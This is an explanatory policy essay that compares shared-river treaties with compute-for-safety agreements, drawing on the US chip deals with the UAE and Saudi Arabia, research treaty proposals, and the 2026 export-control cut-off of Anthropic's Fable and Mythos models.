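# River treaties as templates for international agreements that trade access to computing power for AI safety commitments

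## What is a compute-for-safety agreement, and what is a river treaty?

In a compute-for-safety agreement, one state (the supplier state) gives another (the recipient state) access to the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the recipient makes commitments in return about how it will build, test, secure or use AI. A river treaty is an agreement between states that share a river. It usually settles how much water each may use or how they divide the gains from the water, and it often creates a body to manage the arrangement. In both cases, one side can withhold something the other needs. States that share rivers have faced this problem for much longer than buyers of chips have, and they have left a long record of which terms held and which failed.

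### A bargain over chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has capital and energy but no industry that can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the chips that AI developers want, and US export law gives the Commerce Department a say over which foreign buyers may have them. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States concluded a technology cooperation deal that covered AI and semiconductors. On 19 November 2025 the department authorised sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips. The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). It did not list the requirements but said it would monitor compliance.

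In July 2026 the department went further with a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which lets UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and a number of American AI companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Other buyers there still need one, unless the department adds them to the approved list. It decides such requests case by case, based on US security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record of compliance. The two Emirati companies have until 6 April 2027 to become US companies. If they miss the date, they must apply to keep their status.

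This deal combines several kinds of promise, and only some of them concern safety. The security and reporting requirements concern it in a narrow sense, because they address chip diversion, which means moving controlled chips, or remote use of them, to a party that is not allowed to have them. The demand that a company become American concerns ownership. The department also justified the closer relationship by pointing to more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and to Emirati help against Iran, which are ordinary considerations in diplomacy. A compute-for-safety agreement in the full sense would centre on promises about AI itself.

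### Compute, frontier models and model weights

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. The draft text *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines compute slightly more broadly, to include other electronic resources, which could cover memory chips, also in short supply. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Running the model, or inference, is the much smaller computation that answers each request.

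A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that staying at the frontier costs 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as the year before, so a fixed number of chips covers less of what a frontier model requires every year. Drawing on an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, the paper also reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models. Nearly every other state is a potential recipient of computing power under a compute-for-safety agreement.

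Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model without the developer's help. Moonshot and other developers publish the weights of some models, known as open-weight models. American companies mostly keep the weights of their strongest models secret. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, setting the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. The Trump administration rescinded that framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

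### Four forms of access

A supplier state can give access to compute in four ways, and they differ mainly in what it can take back afterwards.

The supplier can let its companies export chips, as with the 35,000 chips for G42. The recipient then owns the machines and keeps them on its own soil. The supplier has the most leverage before shipment. Afterwards it depends on reports, inspections and the buyer's need for new chips before long. According to the commentary to a draft AI treaty, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, AI chips last only a few years. The draft would therefore restrict chip-making equipment more tightly than chips, because a state with its own factories no longer has to buy replacements from the supplier.

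A second form is a data centre that a company from the supplier state builds and runs in the recipient state. The July 2026 rule also covers this form. It allows American companies on the approved list, and their UAE subsidiaries, to import chips for data centres in the UAE, along with security equipment such as thermal imaging cameras. The operator is subject to the supplier state's law, but the recipient state could take control of the building, the land and the power lines.

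Cheap electricity gives a country less of an advantage in hosting computing power than it might seem. Lokshin (2026) modelled trade in computing services across 85 countries for the World Bank in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*. Hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Modest obstacles in regulation, finance or trust can cancel that advantage. Lokshin argues that most energy-rich countries are held back by a lack of institutional credibility, including in their data rules and power contracts, and by weak political alignment with buyers.

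In the third form, the chips stay in the supplier state. Users in the recipient state rent time on them over the internet to train or run their own models, and they lose access if the operator closes their account.

The fourth form gives the least control to the recipient, who sends requests to a finished model and receives answers but holds neither the chips nor the weights. Most states get their frontier AI this way, and they can lose it quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American developer, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report that legal commentators saw the licence requirement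 as the first use of export controls on access to a running model. Earlier controls had covered shipments of chips or transfers of weights, and US lawyers had not generally treated foreign use of American software services as an export.

A supplier could also hand over the weights of a frontier model, but it could never take them back, so weights are a poor thing to trade for promises the recipient must keep over time.

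### What a river treaty does

The world's 313 international river basins carry nearly 60% of its river flow. *Transboundary water allocation in practice* (McCracken, Turgul and colleagues, 2026) examines 768 international freshwater agreements from 1820 to 2025 and finds that only 299 of them, or 39%, contain a mechanism for allocating water. Two thirds of the basins have some legal arrangement, and about half have at least one agreement that allocates surface water.

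Of the 284 agreements that allocate surface water, 66 set fixed quantities and 46 leave the decision to a commission or similar body. The largest group, 69 agreements, does not clearly define the method. Just three use benefit sharing, which means dividing the gains from a shared resource, such as power or money, instead of the resource itself. (AI researchers use the phrase more loosely. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025) applies it to efforts to spread the benefits of AI more widely.) McCracken and colleagues do not count an exchange of water for something unrelated to water as benefit sharing. Compute for safety is closer to that kind of exchange than to benefit sharing, because the recipient gives promises in return for compute.

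The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 illustrates the main parts of a river treaty. With the World Bank as broker, India and Pakistan divided six rivers. India took the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej. Pakistan took the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, although India may use some of their water for irrigation and hydropower before it crosses the border. The treaty also created the Permanent Indus Commission, through which the two states exchange information and first try to settle disagreements. If the commissioners fail, the dispute can go to a neutral engineer or to arbitration.

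An older and simpler treaty, from 1906, took the form of a trade. The United States promised to deliver 60,000 acre-feet (roughly 74 million cubic metres) of Rio Grande water to Mexico each year, and Mexico gave up its legal claims over the water that American farmers had already taken.

### Two rules of international water law

States that share a river have obligations to one another even without a treaty, though it took a long argument to establish them. In October 1894 Mexico complained that American irrigation was ruining communities below Ciudad Juárez. The US Attorney General, Judson Harmon, responded with a legal opinion that a state has absolute sovereignty within its own territory, and so could divert the river as it pleased. Downstream states claimed, just as sweepingly, that sovereignty entitled them to the river's undiminished natural flow. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Rivers*,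 point out that both claims start from the same idea of sovereignty and cannot both be right. The United States eventually negotiated the 1906 treaty with Mexico instead of acting on Harmon's opinion.

A 1957 arbitration between France and Spain did the most to settle the general question. France wanted to divert water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees for a hydroelectric scheme and return it to the river before the border. Spain argued that France needed its consent. The tribunal refused Spain a veto, but held that an upstream state must consult in good faith and give real weight to its neighbour's interests. Spain also feared that it would depend on France for its water. The arbitrators thought this fear unfounded on the facts, since France could not stop the flow without seriously harming itself.

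The United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), in force since August 2014, contains the two basic rules. Article 5 requires each state to use a shared river in an equitable and reasonable manner. Relevant factors include the river's natural features, the social and economic needs of the states along it, and the effect of one state's use on the others. Article 7 requires each state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to the others. This is a duty of care, not a ban on every harmful effect. A new dam can raise both the question of whether the upstream state's share is fair and the question of whether it has done enough to protect farms downstream.

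McCaffrey's introductory note for the United Nations, *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses*, describes the convention as a framework that states can adjust to a particular river. The United States has not joined, though Gambia, Zimbabwe and Kazakhstan have ratified it since 2023. A commentary on the law site Just Security argues that the convention's two main rules already reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. No similar convention covers chips or AI models, so a state receiving computing power would have to rely almost entirely on the agreement it signs for protection.

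### The rivers

Nine river systems supply most of the evidence:

- Columbia: Canada stores water that gives the United States more power and fewer floods, and under a treaty of 1961 it receives half of the extra power.
- Indus: India and Pakistan divided the rivers in 1960, and India suspended the treaty in 2025.
- Ganges: India and Bangladesh share the dry-season flow at the Farakka barrage under a thirty-year treaty signed in 1996.
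- Paraná: Brazil and Paraguay own the Itaipu dam jointly under a treaty of 1973, and each has a right to half of its power.
- Orange-Senqu: Lesotho sells water from its highlands to South Africa under a treaty of 1986.
- Rio Grande and Colorado: the United States and Mexico each owe the other water under a treaty of 1944.
- Mekong: Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam have had a joint commission since 1995, but China, furthest upstream, is not a member.
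- Syr Darya: Kyrgyzstan stores water for irrigation in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, and an agreement of 1998 provided for fuel in return.
- Senegal: Mali, Mauritania and Senegal own dams in common through a basin organisation that they founded in 1972 and Guinea later joined.

### Setting the two side by side

The Lesotho treaty is the plainest sale on the list, so it makes a convenient partner for the chip deal with the UAE.

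| | River treaty | Compute-for-safety agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the supply | Upstream state (Lesotho) | Supplier state (United States) |
| Who depends on it | Downstream state (South Africa) | Recipient state (UAE) |
| What the first gives | Water, or its benefits such as power and flood control | Access: exported chips, a hosted data centre, remote use, or a finished model |
| What the second gives | Payment, in money, power, fuel or dropped legal claims | Safety commitments, such as guarding chips against diversion |

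The analogy is weakest in the bottom row. Lesotho can tell whether South Africa's money has arrived, but a safety commitment is a promise about conduct, and the supplier has to find out whether the recipient is keeping it.

Most writing on AI agreements uses models other than river treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and concluded that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined five cases: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the body that polices the chemical weapons ban, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention. *Hardware-Level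 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for an agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Those precedents are strong on inspection but less useful for an exchange in which supply is the main subject. Wasil and colleagues find that the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies offer members help with peaceful uses, but as an incentive to take part in a system meant to stop weapons. States usually negotiate river treaties over the water itself, and one of them often controls the flow.

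Published work seems to contain no direct comparison of river treaties and compute agreements. The closest is *Lesson from India-Pakistan*, in which Passi (2025) treats India's suspension of the Indus treaty as the use of a chokepoint and considers what Taiwan should learn from it about its sea lanes and undersea cables. Woodward and Rogoyski take their precedents from encryption, satellite navigation and Cold War export controls. The comparison therefore has to combine separate literatures on rivers and AI governance, and findings about dams may not apply to data centres. Hatz defends the nuclear analogy on the grounds that it is useful to learn that a successful policy would not work for AI, and why. The same defence applies to rivers.

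## What have researchers proposed that states exchange for access?

The UAE approvals attach security and reporting conditions to chips. Researchers have drafted agreements that would require far more, though no government has put one into force. Each draft has to specify who grants access, who promises what, and how members treat states that stay out or break their commitments.

### Chips for Peace

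*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most states that accept its terms. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, and those that gain most from it would share the benefits, especially with members in the developing world. They would all coordinate export controls on chips and cloud computing so that non-members could not undercut the rules. The proposal takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promised help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology along with measures against its dangers.

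Benefit sharing here compensates states for the cost of regulating AI and enforcing the controls. The benefits need not be chips. O'Keefe's list includes subsidised use of finished models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated capacity for running them, and cash. He wants recipient states to take the lead in saying which benefits would attract them. Some of these states feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short of similar promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

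A central organisation would write the safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts and other members would then review compliance. A state that failed the review could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. That threat depends on control of supply, and O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the chip supply chain by value.

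O'Keefe also writes that the plan's weak point is that a recipient could break the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets", such as chips or model weights. Remote access largely avoids this problem because the supplier can end it, but it leaves the recipient more exposed. He says that sharing must empower recipients and hold up if they defect, but leaves open how to design it.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

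In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using access to chips as the incentive for states to meet AI safeguards. An International AI Agency would develop the safeguards, monitor whether states met them, and help members with skills and computing infrastructure. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had failed to meet the safeguards. This agreement is modeled on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which similarly restricts nuclear exports.

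In Belfield's proposal, chip-producing states grant access to chips, and importing states promise to regulate frontier AI and track their chips. A state that stays out cannot build up a large stock of advanced chips, and a state that breaks the rules loses its chip imports until it complies again. Belfield expects this threat to work because chips become outdated within years or even months, which makes them hard to stockpile.

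The agreement would need only a few active participants, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would leave most trade alone, since the chips in question make up less than 1% of high-end chips. Belfield proposes building it in stages, starting with a registry that could run on reports from six companies, then adding audits and security features on the chips, and finally conditional access. This could take decades; the IAEA needed thirteen years after its founding to settle on its model inspection agreement.

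Belfield concedes that the scheme would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries. It would also divide states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not, a long-standing complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large buyers without frontier AI rules, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could resent it. China might see it as hostile, although Belfield points out that current controls already cut China off and that the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. The scheme assumes that AI progress will keep depending on ever more compute, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

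### The conditional AI safety treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a new treaty whose duties would begin once a model's training passes a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test models, would set and revise the threshold.

Above that line, the institutes would test a model during development, with some access to its inner workings. Accredited auditors would examine the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure development paused. Cloud companies would check who their customers were and report how much compute each one used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need both the United States and China.

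Scholefield and colleagues leave the training-compute threshold open. The proposals they reviewed use thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. European Union law uses 10<sup>25</sup>, and a Biden administration order used 10<sup>26</sup>. Any figure would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute.

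The treaty grants no chips or models and sets no penalty for a state that ignores its duties. Scholefield and colleagues discuss incentives separately and consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising. They cite a proposal by Trager and others in which an international body certifies states, and certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Without some such addition, the treaty covers only the safety side of a compute-for-safety agreement.

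### The draft led by the United States and China

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve in writing any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

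Each member would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into declared facilities. This would apply to any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models under monitoring.

Access in this draft therefore means permission to own, buy and use chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, while sales to non-members would be denied by default. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, even between members, to guard against a country joining, building its own factories and then withdrawing. Non-members could still rent monitored chips located in member states, although the commentary allows for ending such rentals too. Members would respond to a violation first with diplomatic pressure and sanctions,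 and could then disrupt the violator's AI projects. The draft also allows for mechanisms for the governing council to switch off chips whose use it could not verify.

The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the agreement, and that the political will to make the agreement did not exist in 2025.

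The promise to leave existing uses alone also depends on a judgement Scher and colleagues made in August 2025, that running the models of that time would do little to advance superintelligence. They therefore focused their controls on training, but warned that more capable models would also require controls on use, which would be more invasive. Models have improved greatly since then, so an agreement written now might have to restrict more of what people already do with AI.

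### Which promises could an outsider check?

The safety commitments in these proposals overlap. The last column of this table gives a rough judgement of what another state could verify without entering a data centre or gaining special access to a model.

| Safety commitment | Who proposes it | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities before release | O'Keefe; Belfield; Scholefield and colleagues | Partly. Outsiders can test a model after release |
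| Protect model weights from theft | O'Keefe; Belfield; Scholefield and colleagues | No. This takes an audit on the inside |
| Report large training runs | Belfield; Scholefield and colleagues; Scher and colleagues | Partly. Large data centres are visible, but their work is not |
| Report incidents | Scholefield and colleagues | Partly. Public harm tends to come out, while failures inside a company may not |
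| Pause or cap training | Scholefield and colleagues; Scher and colleagues | Mostly no |
| Track chips and prevent diversion | Belfield; Scher and colleagues | Partly, through customs and sales records |
| Stop research that makes training cheaper | Scher and colleagues | Mostly no. A few people with ordinary computers may be enough |

A state could know where a rival's data centre is and still miss a training run that breaks a cap. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s. They also calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 would need little more than a day.

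Better access would not solve every problem either. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that present tests cannot certify a model as safe. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, several of these proposals depend on tools that have not yet been developed to the necessary standard, such as meters on the chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

Most of the duties in the table would fall on states that have frontier developers. A recipient that only hosts chips or rents time on them has no frontier training runs to cap and few models to test, but it can promise to guard weights, track chips and report on large customers. To a supplier mainly worried about catastrophic AI, these promises may matter less than similar ones from a rival supplier. This may explain why Scher and colleagues begin with the United States and China.

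### Why a supplier would share, and why it might refuse

Dennis and colleagues group the motives for sharing AI's benefits under economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the leading states. The geopolitical motive fits an exchange best. A state with a small AI industry may ignore or reject common safety standards because it fears they will hold that industry back. Making access depend on joining the standards gives the state a reason to accept them.

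A supplier may also want to reduce the risks that companies and states take in an AI race. They take more risks when coming second looks disastrous, and a credible promise to share the gains makes it look less bad. Sharing some kinds of AI, such as systems that defend computer networks or detect new diseases, protects the supplier directly. A supplier may instead want allies, customers or help in enforcing its export controls, and a deal made for those reasons need not contain any safety commitments.

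Sharing can also make AI more dangerous, and Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. First, more people would have systems that could help them build weapons, including biological ones, and governments would find it harder to hold everyone to the same security standards. Second, having more developers at the frontier would increase competition, and with it the pressure to release quickly and cut back on testing. Some models of AI races suggest that giving technology to a state that is behind could lead it to enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

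The form of access matters because it determines which safeguards are possible. A cloud company can try to detect risky training on its machines, and a developer that keeps its model's weights can limit what users do with the model. Exported chips allow neither unless the supplier builds controls into them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes building tamper-resistant modules into chips, which would let auditors check compliance wherever the chips went. The paper acknowledges that the leading AI nations may not want such modules in their own chips, but notes that export controls already make access conditional.

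Supplier states also have simpler reasons to refuse. Advanced chips are scarce, so sending them abroad could slow a country's own developers. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. Voters may object to the cost, too. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid.

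### Conditions as control by another name

Recipients can see the same conditions as a way of keeping them dependent. Dennis and colleagues describe how a supplier could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. A deal could also begin on good terms and turn coercive once hospitals, schools and companies relied on the supplier's models. Even monitoring built into chips for safety would limit what a recipient could do with the chips.

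*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by contrast, implies that poorer states have some claim to compute before they promise anything. It counts the unequal distribution and possible monopolisation of compute, data and chips among the risks of AI. It calls for international consensus on managing these resources and for controlled flows of compute across borders, so that developing countries can catch up. Its models include World Trade Organization rules on fair access and technology transfer. Mexico had likewise claimed Rio Grande water as a right before the 1906 treaty turned the dispute into a trade.

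Recipients can point to recent experience. The Biden administration's January 2025 framework gave eighteen close allies preferential access and other states less. In June 2026 foreign users lost access to the Mythos and Fable models, although they had broken no promise. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had bypassed the models' safety guardrails and exposed abilities useful for cyberattacks. The model that came back in July had tighter guardrails.

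That cut-off may have had a sound safety reason, but it shows that recipients also need commitments from suppliers, particularly about when access can stop and who decides. O'Keefe expects that allies may want procedures to check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Dennis and colleagues want any promise to share to come with credible assurances, and they want poorer countries to have a place in designing the terms.

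## What access deals have governments made, and what became of their conditions?

The American chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the closest to the agreements that researchers have drafted. The United States controlled chips that two rich states wanted, and it attached conditions to access, then changed the terms several times between January 2025 and July 2026. Its policy on finished models was just as changeable. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off every foreign user of two frontier models within hours, then lifted the order less than three weeks later.

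### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most states, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, fell in between. Each faced a ceiling on its imports equal to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Companies could earn larger allowances by meeting American security standards, and the administration offered to double the ceiling of any state that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

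That last offer had some features of a compute-for-safety agreement. Every state in the middle tier could see the terms and what it would gain by accepting them. But states qualified by promising to protect technology, and did not have to test models or restrain their developers.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, arguing that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

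American regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. But according to the July 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, enforces it only for three groups of countries and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a state under an arms embargo. Buyers in most other countries need no licence, so the US government has no licence to attach conditions to. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were still in the groups that needed one.

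### The Gulf deals of 2025

The announcement coincided with the start of President Trump's visit to the Gulf, during which American technology companies announced many deals with Saudi, Emirati and Qatari partners. The UAE also signed its framework for AI cooperation with the United States. One of the framework's terms, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), is a promise by the UAE to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

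The Gulf companies expected far more chips than they got. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had sought 100,000 a year and that Humain had announced 600,000 over three years. The approvals of November 2025 allowed each company 35,000, enough to fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts.

Several parts of the American government had slowed the sales. The Commerce Department reportedly approved them only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. The State Department hinted at concerns about transferring sensitive technology, possibly because of G42's reported ties to China's Huawei. Members of Congress repeated warnings from the intelligence agencies about the UAE's wider relationship with China. The approvals followed an Emirati official's purchase of a large stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families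 of President Trump and his Middle East envoy.

Deliveries were slow too. Humain had received at least some chips by December 2025. By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size.

Neither the government nor the companies have since published the security and reporting requirements. When the Commerce Department announced the approvals, it said that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials were still working out the details. According to Just Security, one requirement in the export licences limited China's ability to use data centres in the UAE remotely. Outsiders cannot tell whether G42 and Humain met the other requirements, or whether BIS found a breach.

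### The July 2026 rule

BIS replaced this arrangement for the UAE with a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register four days later. The rule moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and into a favoured group with America's long-standing allies in Europe and Asia. The change went well beyond AI. The Emirati government and approved companies can receive certain military items, satellites and civil nuclear power equipment without individual licences, and BIS dropped restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes.

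The UAE's removal from the missile group would by itself have freed every buyer there from the licence requirement for AI chips, so BIS restored the requirement and exempted a list of recipients. The list includes Emirati government agencies (but not state-owned corporations or government contractors), G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply to BIS to join, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

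G42, the main Emirati buyer, no longer needs a licence, so the conditions in its licences no longer bind it. BIS still has some leverage because separate rules against dangerous uses and users continue to apply, and the approvals of G42 and Core42 expire automatically on their April 2027 deadline for becoming American companies unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

BIS gave mainly military and commercial reasons. It cited Emirati investment, Emirati help against Iran, and the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024. BIS also praised the UAE's controls on sensitive trade and said that an American export control officer in the country works with local authorities to stop diversion. None of its reasons concerned how Emirati companies would build or test AI.

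Critics doubt that the United States got much in return. Just Security argues that the UAE made no new security commitments and offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Removing the licences also removed the limits on Chinese remote access, and American officials would find it harder to protect model weights in Emirati data centres because they could see less of what happened there and had less legal authority to act. If G42 keeps its promise to become an American company, mostly owned by American investors, that would restore some oversight.

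The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. BIS pointed to promises the UAE had already made and now reaffirmed, including the investment pledge and a commitment to prevent diversion, whereas the critics were looking for new ones. The critics' strongest point concerns enforcement. A licence gives the supplier a reason to ask for reports before each new shipment, and an exemption ends that routine even if every promise remains in force.

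The UAE's position is not secure either, because BIS issued the rule without public comment and a later administration could reverse it the same way. According to Just Security, that could happen if relationships in the region shift or the leadership in Washington changes.

### Were any of the conditions safety commitments?

The table lists the known conditions of access in the order they arose. It classifies them as security (guarding chips and technology), investment, alignment against China, or safety.

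| Condition | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: import ceilings, with larger allowances for buyers that met security standards | Security | Commerce withdrew it in May 2025 |
| UAE framework: matching investment in American AI infrastructure | Investment | The UAE reaffirmed it in July 2026 |
| UAE commitment to prevent diversion of American technology | Security | BIS cited it as a reason for the July rule |
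| Security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain | Security | Unpublished; no longer bind G42's purchases |
| Licence limits on Chinese remote use of Emirati data centres | Alignment against China, and security | Lapsed for buyers that no longer need a licence |
| G42 and Core42 to become American companies | Ownership, closest to security | Due by 6 April 2027 |
| Rules against dangerous end uses and end users | Security | Still apply |

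If safety means how AI developers behave, almost none of these conditions were safety commitments. No published condition requires a Gulf company to test a model before release, report an incident or limit a training run. If safety also includes securing AI, the rules against chip diversion and remote misuse count, and most of the conditions in the table relate to safety. Those rules protect American technology from rivals, but they would do little about a dangerous model that G42 trained.

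The unpublished requirements may have covered model weights or the data centres' customers. They probably did not cover testing, since the Commerce Department described them only as security and reporting requirements and assigned its export control office to monitor them.

One practical reason for the omission is that neither G42 nor Humain was a leading developer in 2025. But Gulf officials wanted the best chips partly so that their companies could train their own frontier models, and the published terms do not require anyone to test those models.

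### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 had a safety justification. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their strongest models before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received the Commerce Department's order to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

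The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular activity, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. According to Just Security's legal commentary, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

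The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the order. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

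The department restored access in stages, letting selected American partners use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. The Atlantic Council reports that the settlement still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, so only Fable 5 returned to users abroad on 1 July.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the conditions in a letter to Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. These promises come closer to safety commitments than anything in the Gulf deals because they concern how a developer secures and releases AI, but a company made them to its own government. The department kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short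 or circumstances changed, so foreign users' access depends on a private agreement that their governments are not party to.

### What the withdrawal meant abroad

The direct damage was probably limited. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short for most organisations to build it into their work, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

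The British case also shows how little a state could gain by contributing to safety. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but British users lost access along with everyone else. No agreement gave the British government the right to receive notice, see the evidence or appeal.

The political effect was larger. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called the cut-off a significant step towards making it normal to deny service to foreigners in this way (*Dependence Day?*, 2026). Nolan (2026) collected reactions from across Europe in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the European Union (EU)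 to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

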